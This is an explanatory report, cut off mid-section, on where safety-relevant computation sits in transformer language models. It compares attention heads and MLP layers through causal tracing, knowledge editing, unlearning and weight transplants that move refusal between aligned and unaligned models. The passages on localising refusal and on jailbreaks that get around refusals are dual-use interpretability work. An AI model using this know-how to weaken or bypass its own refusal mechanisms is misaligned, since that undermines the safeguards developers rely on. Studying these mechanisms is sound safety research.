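# MLP layers and attention heads: where safety-relevant computation happens in language models

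## Attention heads, MLP layers and what it means for a behaviour to be located in one of them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a score for every token that might come next. Almost all current models are transformers, which consist mainly of two kinds of component, stacked in alternation. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP layers (short for "multilayer perceptron", and called "feed-forward layers" in many papers) transform the information at each position separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer models by working out what each of these parts does.

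Where a behaviour is located in a model matters in practice to people who work on AI safety. If a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on a few components, a small amount of further training could damage it, but developers would also know which parts to monitor. The safety-relevant behaviours considered here are refusal of harmful requests; over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request; lying; toxic text; and emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly well outside that set. Factual recall is not a safety behaviour, but it serves as the reference case because researchers developed many of their methods on it. Much of the search for safety components has started with attention heads. Whether that is a sensible place to start depends partly on how the model is built and partly on what "located in" means.

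### One layer, step by step

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word, and each layer then adds to it twice. Write *x* for the vector that enters a layer. The attention heads compute an update *a* from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, which gives *x* + *a*. The MLP layer takes that sum as its input and computes a second update, *m*. What leaves the layer is

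x + a + m, where m = MLP(x + a)

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) use this formula for a layer in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. It leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each component uses it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

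Components only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus every update so far. Much of the field's vocabulary for this comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel. A component "reads" by taking a linear projection of the stream and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Whatever one component writes stays there until another adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

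An attention head does two separable things. Its query and key matrices set how much weight it gives to each position. Its value and output matrices set what it copies from those positions and in what form it adds the result to the current one. For position *i* the head's output is

head(i) = Σ A(i,j) · W_O W_V x(j), summed over positions j up to i

where the weights A(i,j) are positive and add up to one. Given those weights, the rest is linear: a weighted average of vectors, passed through a fixed matrix. The only nonlinear part is the choice of where to copy from. A head is therefore well suited to fetching things and badly suited to combining them, since for a given set of weights its response to two properties together is just the sum of its responses to each.

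The MLP layer has the opposite profile. It has no access to any other position, but it can compute a nonlinear function of the vector at its own. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for Llama-style models:

MLP(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

In Llama-3.1-8B, W_gate and W_up each turn the 4,096 numbers into 14,336. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each of the 14,336 products is the activation of one MLP neuron. W_down multiplies each activation by that neuron's own output vector and adds up the results. Each neuron therefore has an input pattern that activates it and a vector that it adds to the stream, and the two can be unrelated. A neuron can stay near zero until a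 particular combination of properties appears, then move the stream in a new direction.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a hypothetical circuit to show how the two components work together. A toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Removing the head leaves the neuron with only "Peace" to work with, while removing the neuron leaves both words at the right position with nothing to turn them into a prediction. Whether the head or the neuron contains the knowledge that "Prize" comes next depends on what counts as containing it.

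Refusal raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The harmful meaning of a request usually lies across several tokens, so any refusal that depends on that meaning must involve attention. The model must then turn the combined meaning into the opening words of "I can't help with that". MLP layers seem plausible candidates for this step, but attention heads can also make refusal words more likely, and the architecture alone does not show how the work is divided.

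### How much of the model is MLP?

MLP layers hold most of the weights in Llama 3 8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report, lists 32 layers for this model, a stream width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, and 32 heads per layer that share 8 sets of keys and values. In each layer, attention has four matrices. The query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights each. The key and value matrices are a quarter of that size, at 4.2 million each, because every four heads share one set. Together, the four matrices have 41.9 million weights. The MLP has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, with 58.7 million weights each and 176.2 million in total, or about 81% of the layer's weights. Over 32 layers, the MLPs have 5.6 billion weights and attention has 1.3 billion. The input and output vocabulary tables add roughly another billion, so MLPs hold about 70% of the weights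 in the whole model.

An older rule of thumb, given by Elhage and colleagues, is that MLP layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's weights. It assumes that each layer has four attention matrices of size d × d and two MLP matrices of size d × 4d, which gives 4d² attention weights and 8d² MLP weights. Llama has only 2.5d² attention weights per layer because its attention heads share keys and values, and it has 10.5d² MLP weights because it uses three MLP matrices with a width of 3.5d. This raises the MLP share to about 81%. The share is higher still in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them per token. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives dimensions for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, which imply that its 48 layers hold about 29 billion MLP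 weights out of 30.5 billion weights in total, or 95%. But only 8 of the 128 experts in a layer run on any one token, so MLP weights make up about 1.8 billion of the 3.4 billion weights used for that token.

The answer also depends heavily on the unit. For Llama-3.1-8B:

| Unit | Attention | MLP | MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights per layer | 41.9 million | 176.2 million | 81% |
| Whole attention or MLP layers | 32 | 32 | 50% |
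| Individual heads or neurons | 1,024 | 458,752 | 99.8% |

One head has about 1.3 million weights and one neuron has 12,288, so "eight heads matter" and "eight neurons matter" are claims about parts of the model that differ in size by a factor of about a hundred. Testing 1,024 heads one at a time is also much easier than testing 459,000 neurons, which matters when interpreting a paper that reports its search found heads.

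These counts don't determine a component's causal effect. Even if the head in the "Nobel" circuit were one of a thousand, the completion would still fail without it. The 81% figure is a good reason to look inside MLP layers, but it doesn't show which behaviours depend on them.

### Why researchers looked at the heads first

Elhage and colleagues began with simple transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. They focused on attention partly because it had no counterpart in the image models that earlier work had reverse-engineered, and studying it in isolation allowed a clean mathematical treatment. They had also had much less success in understanding MLP layers, which they called "a major weakness of our work". The clearest way to understand an MLP layer required neurons that each represented one recognisable thing, and they had found few. Attention holds one-third of a normal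 model's weights, but they acknowledged that studying attention alone could explain only a smaller share of the model, because many heads interact with MLP layers.

An induction head works with another attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head then attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at those positions. If a text contains "the cat sat" and later reaches "the cat" again, the pair raises the score of "sat". This works even on repeated strings of random tokens, so the model must be running a general procedure rather than looking up memorised phrases.

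Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked whether this mechanism explains in-context learning in general, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. They followed 34 models through training, ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, and found that induction heads form at the same early point at which in-context learning suddenly improves. They call their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is correlational, and they rate it medium.

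Later experiments have strengthened the causal evidence, at least on suitable tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences, and made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

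The habit of studying attention heads first began with a real success, on a task that consists largely of copying. Researchers then applied the same tools to refusal, which is not obviously a copying task. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) still leaves MLP layers out of its study of refusal, on the grounds that heads are linear, that this makes them easier to analyse, and that the choice follows standard practice in the field. It also acknowledges that MLPs hold 60 to 70% of a model's parameters.

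### Four things "located in" can mean

Someone who says that refusal is located in a component may mean that information about refusal can be read there, that the component writes the signal that produces refusal, that refusal fails without the component, or that training created refusal by changing the component's weights. Each claim requires a different kind of experiment, and a component can pass one test and fail the rest.

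Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a concept can be read from a component's activations. They record the activations on harmful and harmless prompts, fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and test it on other prompts. A common score is AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using refusal as an example, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a good score supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because some earlier layer may have encoded another concept that affects both the activations and the behaviour.

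In a transformer, information that layer 5 writes to the stream may still be there at layer 20, where a probe will find it even if layer 20 did not compute it. Probing a component's own update, *a* or *m*, instead of the whole stream reduces this problem but does not remove it. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that an update can carry plenty of information about harmfulness and add nothing new if the stream already held it. They therefore also fit probes to the stream just before and just after each update and compare the scores.

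Writing is easier to measure, because the stream is a sum. Pick a direction *r*, and the final stream's extent along it splits exactly into contributions:

r · x(final) = r · x(0) + Σ ( r · a + r · m ), summed over layers

Each term is how much one component wrote along *r*. For refusal, a natural choice of *r* is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Weng and colleagues use a variant closer to the output. They convert the stream into token scores before and after each update, measure the shift from compliance words to refusal words, and subtract the average shift on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Without that subtraction, a component that pushed every prompt towards refusal would appear to detect harm.

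This kind of attribution counts only direct contributions. In the "Nobel" circuit, it attributes the whole effect to the neuron because the head adds nothing along the direction of "Prize", even though the neuron depends on the head. The method therefore tends to favour components at the end of a chain. The result also depends on the choice of *r*. A component that writes strongly along the refusal direction halfway through the network may not raise refusal words at the end, so two careful papers can name different components just because they chose a different *r*.

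Testing whether a behaviour depends on a component requires interfering with that component. Ablation replaces the component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. Using zero is cruder because it can put the residual stream into a state that never occurs in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a warning about this in its guidance. Activation patching is more controlled. The researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, a "clean" one that elicits the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that does not, and copies one internal activation from one run into the other.

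Copying activations between runs tests different things depending on the direction. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary on those prompts, meaning that the behaviour fails without its normal output. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient, meaning that restoring its output alone brings the behaviour back. Causal tracing, the method behind the best-known work on factual recall, tests sufficiency, using random noise as the corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In their toy circuit, the necessity test identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while the sufficiency test identifies only the neuron, because a neuron restored from the clean run already carries everything the head contributed to it. Restoring activations therefore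 favours later components, whatever their type, which matters when comparing heads with MLP layers.

They generalise the point with AND and OR gates. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring only one of them doesn't bring the behaviour back, so the sufficiency test misses both. If either is enough, the behaviour survives when only one is corrupted, and the necessity test misses both.

The choice of prompt pair also determines which components the experiment can find. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from the same sentence about the Louvre identifies components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version identifies components that track the language. For refusal, the two prompts would ideally differ only in harmfulness, but such pairs are hard to write because changing whether a request is harmful usually changes its topic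 too.

The either-or case is common in real models. When researchers disabled the heads that supply the right name in one well-studied sentence-completion circuit, backup heads that normally do little took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same thing for whole attention layers during factual recall, where removing one layer increases another's contribution. This self-repair is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair head by head in Pythia-1B, a small open research model, over a million tokens of its training data. It found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, again with a small but noticeable loss left over.

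Self-repair makes a weak ablation result hard to interpret, because the component may do nothing, or it may do a great deal and have a substitute. *The Hydra Effect* also raises the question of whether responsibility for an effect belongs to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. Removing groups of components together helps, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially, so Siu and colleagues use an approximate search. They also state that a set of components that reproduces an effect need not be the smallest such set. Joshi and colleagues add a limit that holds for every intervention. Changing refusal by intervening at some point shows that intervening there works under the tested conditions, but not whether that point is the mechanism the model normally uses or whether the result would hold for new kinds of prompt.

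A weight transplant can show what training changed. It requires two models with the same architecture, typically a base model, pretrained only on text, and a version of it further trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copy chosen matrices from the aligned model into the unaligned one and count how often the resulting hybrid refuses. One hybrid receives all the attention matrices (query, key, value and output), and another receives all the MLP matrices (gate, up and down).

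Unlike a patched activation, which is copied from another run, a head whose weights are transplanted has to compute its output from the inputs its new model provides. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) transplanted a head's weights from a fully trained model into the same model at an earlier point in training, when its performance on the task had dipped below chance. This closed between 35% and 68% of the performance gap, depending on the model's size. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because it could be due to other components that do the task or to earlier ones that feed the head.

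An MLP transplant may have more effect than an attention transplant partly because it moves more weights, over four times as many in a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Transplants also reveal only the differences between two models. Suppose further training taught the toy model to follow "Nobel Peace" with "Laureate" by changing only the neuron's output vector. Transplanting the neuron would transfer the new behaviour and transplanting the head would not, even though the model would still need the head to produce the word.

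## Factual recall and knowledge editing

A typical test of factual recall gives a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and checks whether it continues with "Seattle", which it can only get from its weights. The task is convenient because the answer is usually a single token, the subject's position in the sentence is known, and thousands of other facts fit the same pattern. The best-known evidence that MLP layers matter comes from this task, and researchers have long argued about what that evidence shows.

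The argument matters for safety because some knowledge is dangerous. If a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more contagious depended on a few identifiable layers, developers might be able to remove that knowledge instead of only training the model not to share it.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find which internal activations carry a fact. The method runs a model on the same sentence three times.

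In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally while the researchers store its activations. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran the Space Needle example on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, which gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001 because the rest of the sentence shows that the answer is a city but not which one.

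The restored run starts with the same noise, but at one layer and one token position the researchers replace the activation with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability that comes back:

IE = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

The total effect is the drop from the clean run to the corrupted run, which is 0.922 here. Restoring an activation with an indirect effect of 0.5 would recover a little over half of that drop.

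Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Space Needle"), brought back 8.7 points. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, but the strong effect at this earlier token was a new finding.

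The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that attention and MLP layers have added so far, so this result doesn't separate the two. Restoring only MLP updates at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention updates. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Comparisons of this kind restore several adjacent layers together because each layer's update is too small to have much effect when restored alone (Park and Jo, 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*).

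Meng and colleagues then tested whether the early effect passes through MLP layers. They again restored the clean residual stream at the last subject token, but held the MLP updates at that position at their corrupted values. In the lowest layers, restoring the stream now had no effect. In higher layers, it worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the stream at first only identifies the subject, and that MLP layers in the middle of the network use this to add the relevant facts before the higher layers. Holding the attention updates at their corrupted values instead produced no such transition.

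"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. Attention is also needed before the lookup. In "Space Needle", the final token "le" doesn't identify a landmark until attention heads have brought in "Space" and "Need" from earlier positions, so an MLP update from the clean run already reflects that step. The larger effect of MLP updates (6.6, against 1.6 for attention) is good evidence that they carry the fact, but it doesn't show that MLP layers could retrieve it without attention.

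### Editing a fact in one MLP layer

Tracing finds activations, but a fact missing from the prompt must come from the weights. To test whether MLP weights hold it, Meng and colleagues treated an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values, building on a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues. The key *k* is the list of neuron activations that a subject produces, and the value *v* is the vector that the layer writes to the residual stream. The layer's output matrix, *W*, maps *k* to *v*.

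The simplest memory of this kind adds up one term for each stored pair:

W = Σ v(j) k(j)ᵀ

Multiplying W by a stored key gives that key's value, scaled by the key's squared length, plus every other value, scaled by the dot product of its key with the first key. If the keys are nearly orthogonal, the right value dominates.

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, changes one association in this memory. Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes a key *k\** by averaging the neuron activations at the last subject token over texts that put different random words before the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value *v\**, a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that position. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something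 else. Finally, ROME updates the weights:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the desired value and the layer's current output for k\*. After the update, the new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and including it keeps these unwanted changes as small as possible. The update has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

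To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in nearly all test cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer changed the target fact just as reliably, but the true answer was then more likely on only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects. After ROME inserted the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

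ROME's edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which matched the average tracing results. Editing late attention layers made the model repeat the new answer without generalising well. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so altering both takes two edits.

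MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads its changes over several MLP layers and edits many facts together. For one layer, the update is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and wanted values of the new facts, and K₀ holds keys for knowledge that should stay the same. The improvement is large when there are many edits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, made 100 edits to Mistral-7B, an open model, and measured a success rate of 5% for ROME and 92% for MEMIT.

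Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a theoretical reason to expect MLP layers to store facts. They construct MLPs with *n* weights that can store a number of facts proportional to n / log n, the best rate any design could achieve. They also prove that, under a condition on its activations, an MLP is exactly equivalent to a key-value memory over a set of examples. But this equivalence holds whatever the MLP does, so the fact that a layer can be described as a memory is weak evidence that it stores facts. In their account, attention supplies the query, and because that query is noisy, the model can only use facts that the MLP stores with some margin for error.

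### What a successful edit shows

Tracing pointed to middle MLP layers, and ROME seemed to strongly confirm this by changing facts through edits to those layers. Both results were averages over many facts, so Hase and colleagues checked whether the two matched for individual facts.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit in this model. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. For each fact and layer, the researchers measured the tracing effect of the MLP layers around that layer, as a fraction of the probability lost to the noise. They also recorded a rewrite score, which measures how far an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work better where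 the tracing effect is larger.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression predicting the rewrite score across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Causal tracing explained little of the variation in edit success even when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and goals. These experiments matter because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The other methods were MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. In some versions the edit had to erase a fact or strengthen it, and in another it had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy input, which is very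 close to what causal tracing does. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

A successful edit does not prove that the edited layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

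MLP layers may still be important. Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLP layers, so they compared these layers with each other and not with attention. They also accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the last subject token. But their result does mean that ROME is weaker evidence for MLP storage than it first seemed.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, propose that the mismatch arises because an edit succeeds by changing a step that the fact has to pass through, wherever the model stores it. They looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to process a subject before the model could answer correctly. They gave the chosen layers the real subject and the skipped layers activations from a different one, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. Over 2,000 facts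 for each model, the process usually finished early, on average around layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. It took several layers, often not adjacent. For about 80% of facts, they found an alternative set of layers, usually deeper in the network, that also worked.

The experiments treat each layer as a unit, so they don't show how much attention and the MLP each contribute. It's also unclear whether the model uses the alternative sets without intervention. Still, the results make it hard to defend the idea that each fact is stored in one MLP layer.

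Methods for locating facts in a model's weights are hard to check, partly because nobody knows which weights of an ordinary model encode a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a known answer by fixing which weights will store certain information before the model is trained on it.

### Does attention store facts too?

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-2 and GPT-J, and results from newer models partly differ. Liu and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B. MLP layers had strong effects in the middle of the network, as they did in GPT-2 XL, but attention also had strong effects at the middle and last tokens of the subject, roughly in layers 1 to 5. They concluded that early attention also acts as a memory, and designed a method that edits both MLP layers and attention, dividing the change according to each one's share of the total tracing effect. This gave attention a weight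 of 0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 in Mistral-7B.

Editing both attention and MLP layers brought small gains. After 500 edits on a question-answering benchmark, the success rate in Qwen2.5-7B was 92.1%, compared with 91.1% for MEMIT, which edits only MLP layers. In Mistral-7B, it was 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for MEMIT. These gains may be useful in practice, but given the findings of Hase and colleagues, they are weak evidence that attention stored the facts.

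Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that whether attention or MLP layers mattered more could depend on the test. When they restored clean activations after adding noise (causal tracing), early MLP layers stood out in the GPT and Llama models they highlight, whereas early attention layers stood out in Qwen models. When they severed components instead, MLP layers mattered more in both groups. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the tracing effect by 8%, while doing the same to MLP layers reduced it by 84%.

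In a third test, Choe and colleagues set a component's updates at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens were related to the subject. Blocking early attention sharply reduced this count in most Qwen models. They consider this test more reliable than severing for measuring what attention contributes, and conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual knowledge in attention.

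All three results also fit a different account, in which early attention assembles the subject's name and MLP layers look up the facts. Restoring clean attention updates would bring the rest of the name to the last subject token, where the MLP layers could then look up the fact. Zeroing those updates would leave the MLP layers with only part of the name. The severing test would miss this contribution because the earlier tokens of the name are still noisy, so attention can copy little useful information from them even when it is intact. The severing experiment on GPT-2 XL has the same weakness. Choe and colleagues suggest that differences in how models split names into tokens might help explain their results, which would fit this account.

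Attention could still store some facts. A head's value and output matrices could turn "Needle" directly into a vector that favours "Seattle". Researchers can't tell from the tracing results alone whether attention does this or only fetches the name. They would need to show that attention's update already contains the answer before any MLP layer has processed it.

Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but it was secondary. In all four models in their main analysis, the main early site was in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for models that take speech input, with the largest MLP effects in the middle layers of the language model and weaker attention effects spread more widely. On balance, the evidence favours MLP layers as the main site of factual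 recall, though attention contributes more to its early stages in some models than the original experiments suggested.

### How single-layer tests can understate MLP layers

A test can make MLP layers appear almost irrelevant even when they do most of the computation, as a recent study of masked diffusion models shows. These models generate text by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and each token can attend to tokens both before and after it. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) adapted causal tracing to one such model, LLaDA-8B. They removed information about the subject by masking it instead of adding noise, and rescaled the indirect effect so that 1 means full recovery of the clean answer's probability and 0 means no recovery.

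When they tested one layer at a time, the only component that stood out was attention in layer 0, the first layer. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. Testing the early layers in groups gave a very different result:

| Components restored | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Any one MLP layer | about 0.03 at most |
| Layer-0 attention | 0.238 |
| MLP layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Layer-0 attention and MLP layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

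The eight MLP layers together recover more than three times as much as layer-0 attention does, but their individual effects add up to at most about 0.24, less than a third of their combined effect. A search that ranked components by individual effect would therefore put layer-0 attention far ahead of everything else and might discard every MLP layer.

There are two likely reasons for this. The lookup is spread over several MLP layers, so restoring one supplies only a small part of what the model needs. The layers also depend on one another, so one clean update from the layer below is little help to an MLP layer whose input is still mostly corrupted. No other single component can fully replace layer-0 attention, and restoring it improves the input to all eight MLP layers at once.

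Guo and colleagues investigated layer 0's role by limiting which tokens the subject could attend to in that layer. When the subject could attend only to the words expressing the relation, such as "is in the city of", the layer kept 84% of its effect. When each subject token could attend only to itself, the layer kept 3%. They conclude that attention adds the question to the representation of the subject and that MLP layers then look up the answer. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the subject can't attend to a relation that comes after it, so this particular division of labour may be specific to diffusion models.

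The figure of 0.781 doesn't show that MLP layers can work without attention, because attention had already contributed in the clean run. Testing several layers together can also mislead in the opposite direction. Restoring ten adjacent layers at a time produced a second peak in layers 18 to 25, which Guo and colleagues attribute to many small, redundant contributions rather than to a second lookup.

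MLP layers and attention look closer in importance when researchers remove components than when they restore activations. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) ablated blocks of adjacent layers and compared the effect on words that state facts with the effect on function words. The difference was 9.9 for MLP layers, 7.1 for attention and 9.8 for both together. Attention matters a good deal by this measure, and the two effects are not additive.

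### From facts to hazardous knowledge, honesty and refusal

A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may still encode the answers, and someone who gets past the refusal can obtain them. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. One well-known method, RMU, trains a lower layer so that text about a hazardous subject produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while activations for other text stay mostly unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes RMU and methods that search MLP layers for vectors representing a particular concept and disrupt them.

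Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, target MLP layers because causal tracing of knowledge about 100 entities showed stronger effects from MLP layers than from attention. Severing the MLPs also reduced the effects more than severing attention did. To make a model forget Jackie Chan, for example, their method collects facts about him, rewords them and edits MLP weights so that the model responds to all of them as if it didn't know. Editing each fact separately tends to leave some phrasings that still produce the old answer, so the method pushes all the edits in a similar direction.

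The doubts about editing also apply to unlearning. According to *LACUNA*, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) found that unlearning success doesn't causally depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods select. If most facts have alternative routes through the network, suppressing one route might also leave the knowledge recoverable. Locating the knowledge may not be the main obstacle. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed, varied only the model, and found that models whose internal representations were more separate from one another could forget the target knowledge with less damage to everything else.

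Factual recall also matters for honesty, because a false answer is a lie only if the model had access to the true one. Causal tracing starts from a clean run in which the model answers correctly, so it can show where a recalled fact affects the output, but it can't directly show whether a model had access to the true answer when it gave a false one.

The results about facts may not carry over to refusal. A model must store a huge number of separate associations between subjects and answers, and MLP layers have the capacity for them. Refusal needs far less storage, since the model gives roughly the same response to many different requests. Developers usually train models to refuse after pretraining, when the models have already learned most of their facts. Most harmful requests also lack a single name, like "Space Needle", that researchers could corrupt and then restore.

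Whether MLP layers or attention matters more also depends on the position in the text. The strongest evidence for MLP layers comes from the last token of the subject, partway through the prompt. A refusal begins with the first word of the reply, which the model computes at the last token of the prompt. Even for facts, Meng and colleagues found that attention had the larger effect at the prompt's last token.

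## Refusal moved between models by transplanting weights

Zong and colleagues transplanted weights from two safety-trained ("aligned") models into their unaligned counterparts to find out which weights hold the refusal behavior that safety training adds.

### Two pairs of models and a filtered set of prompts

The Qwen pair consists of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its aligned version, RealSafe-R1-7B. To make the aligned version, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *RealSafe-R1*) collected 15,000 reasoning traces in which the much larger DeepSeek-R1 considers a harmful request and clearly refuses it, then fine-tuned the smaller model on them. About a third of the requests were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

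The Llama pair consists of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a version that someone fine-tuned on a safety dataset and shared online. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as fine-tuned from Llama's instruct version, but they name the other model only as Llama-3.1-8B. If that means the base model, the transplant also carries over changes from Meta's instruction training.

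They built two hybrids from each pair, one with only the attention matrices transplanted and one with only the MLP matrices transplanted. Everything else, including the embeddings, comes from the unaligned model.

Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. The aligned model therefore refuses 100% of them and the unaligned model 0%, and a hybrid's score is the percentage it refuses. They took 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench), read every answer themselves, and counted only explicit refusals that cited harm.

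This filter removes any request that the unaligned model already refuses, and there can be many. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three models that had only been pretrained refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests.

### What the two hybrids recovered

The MLP-only hybrid refused more prompts in all six comparisons:

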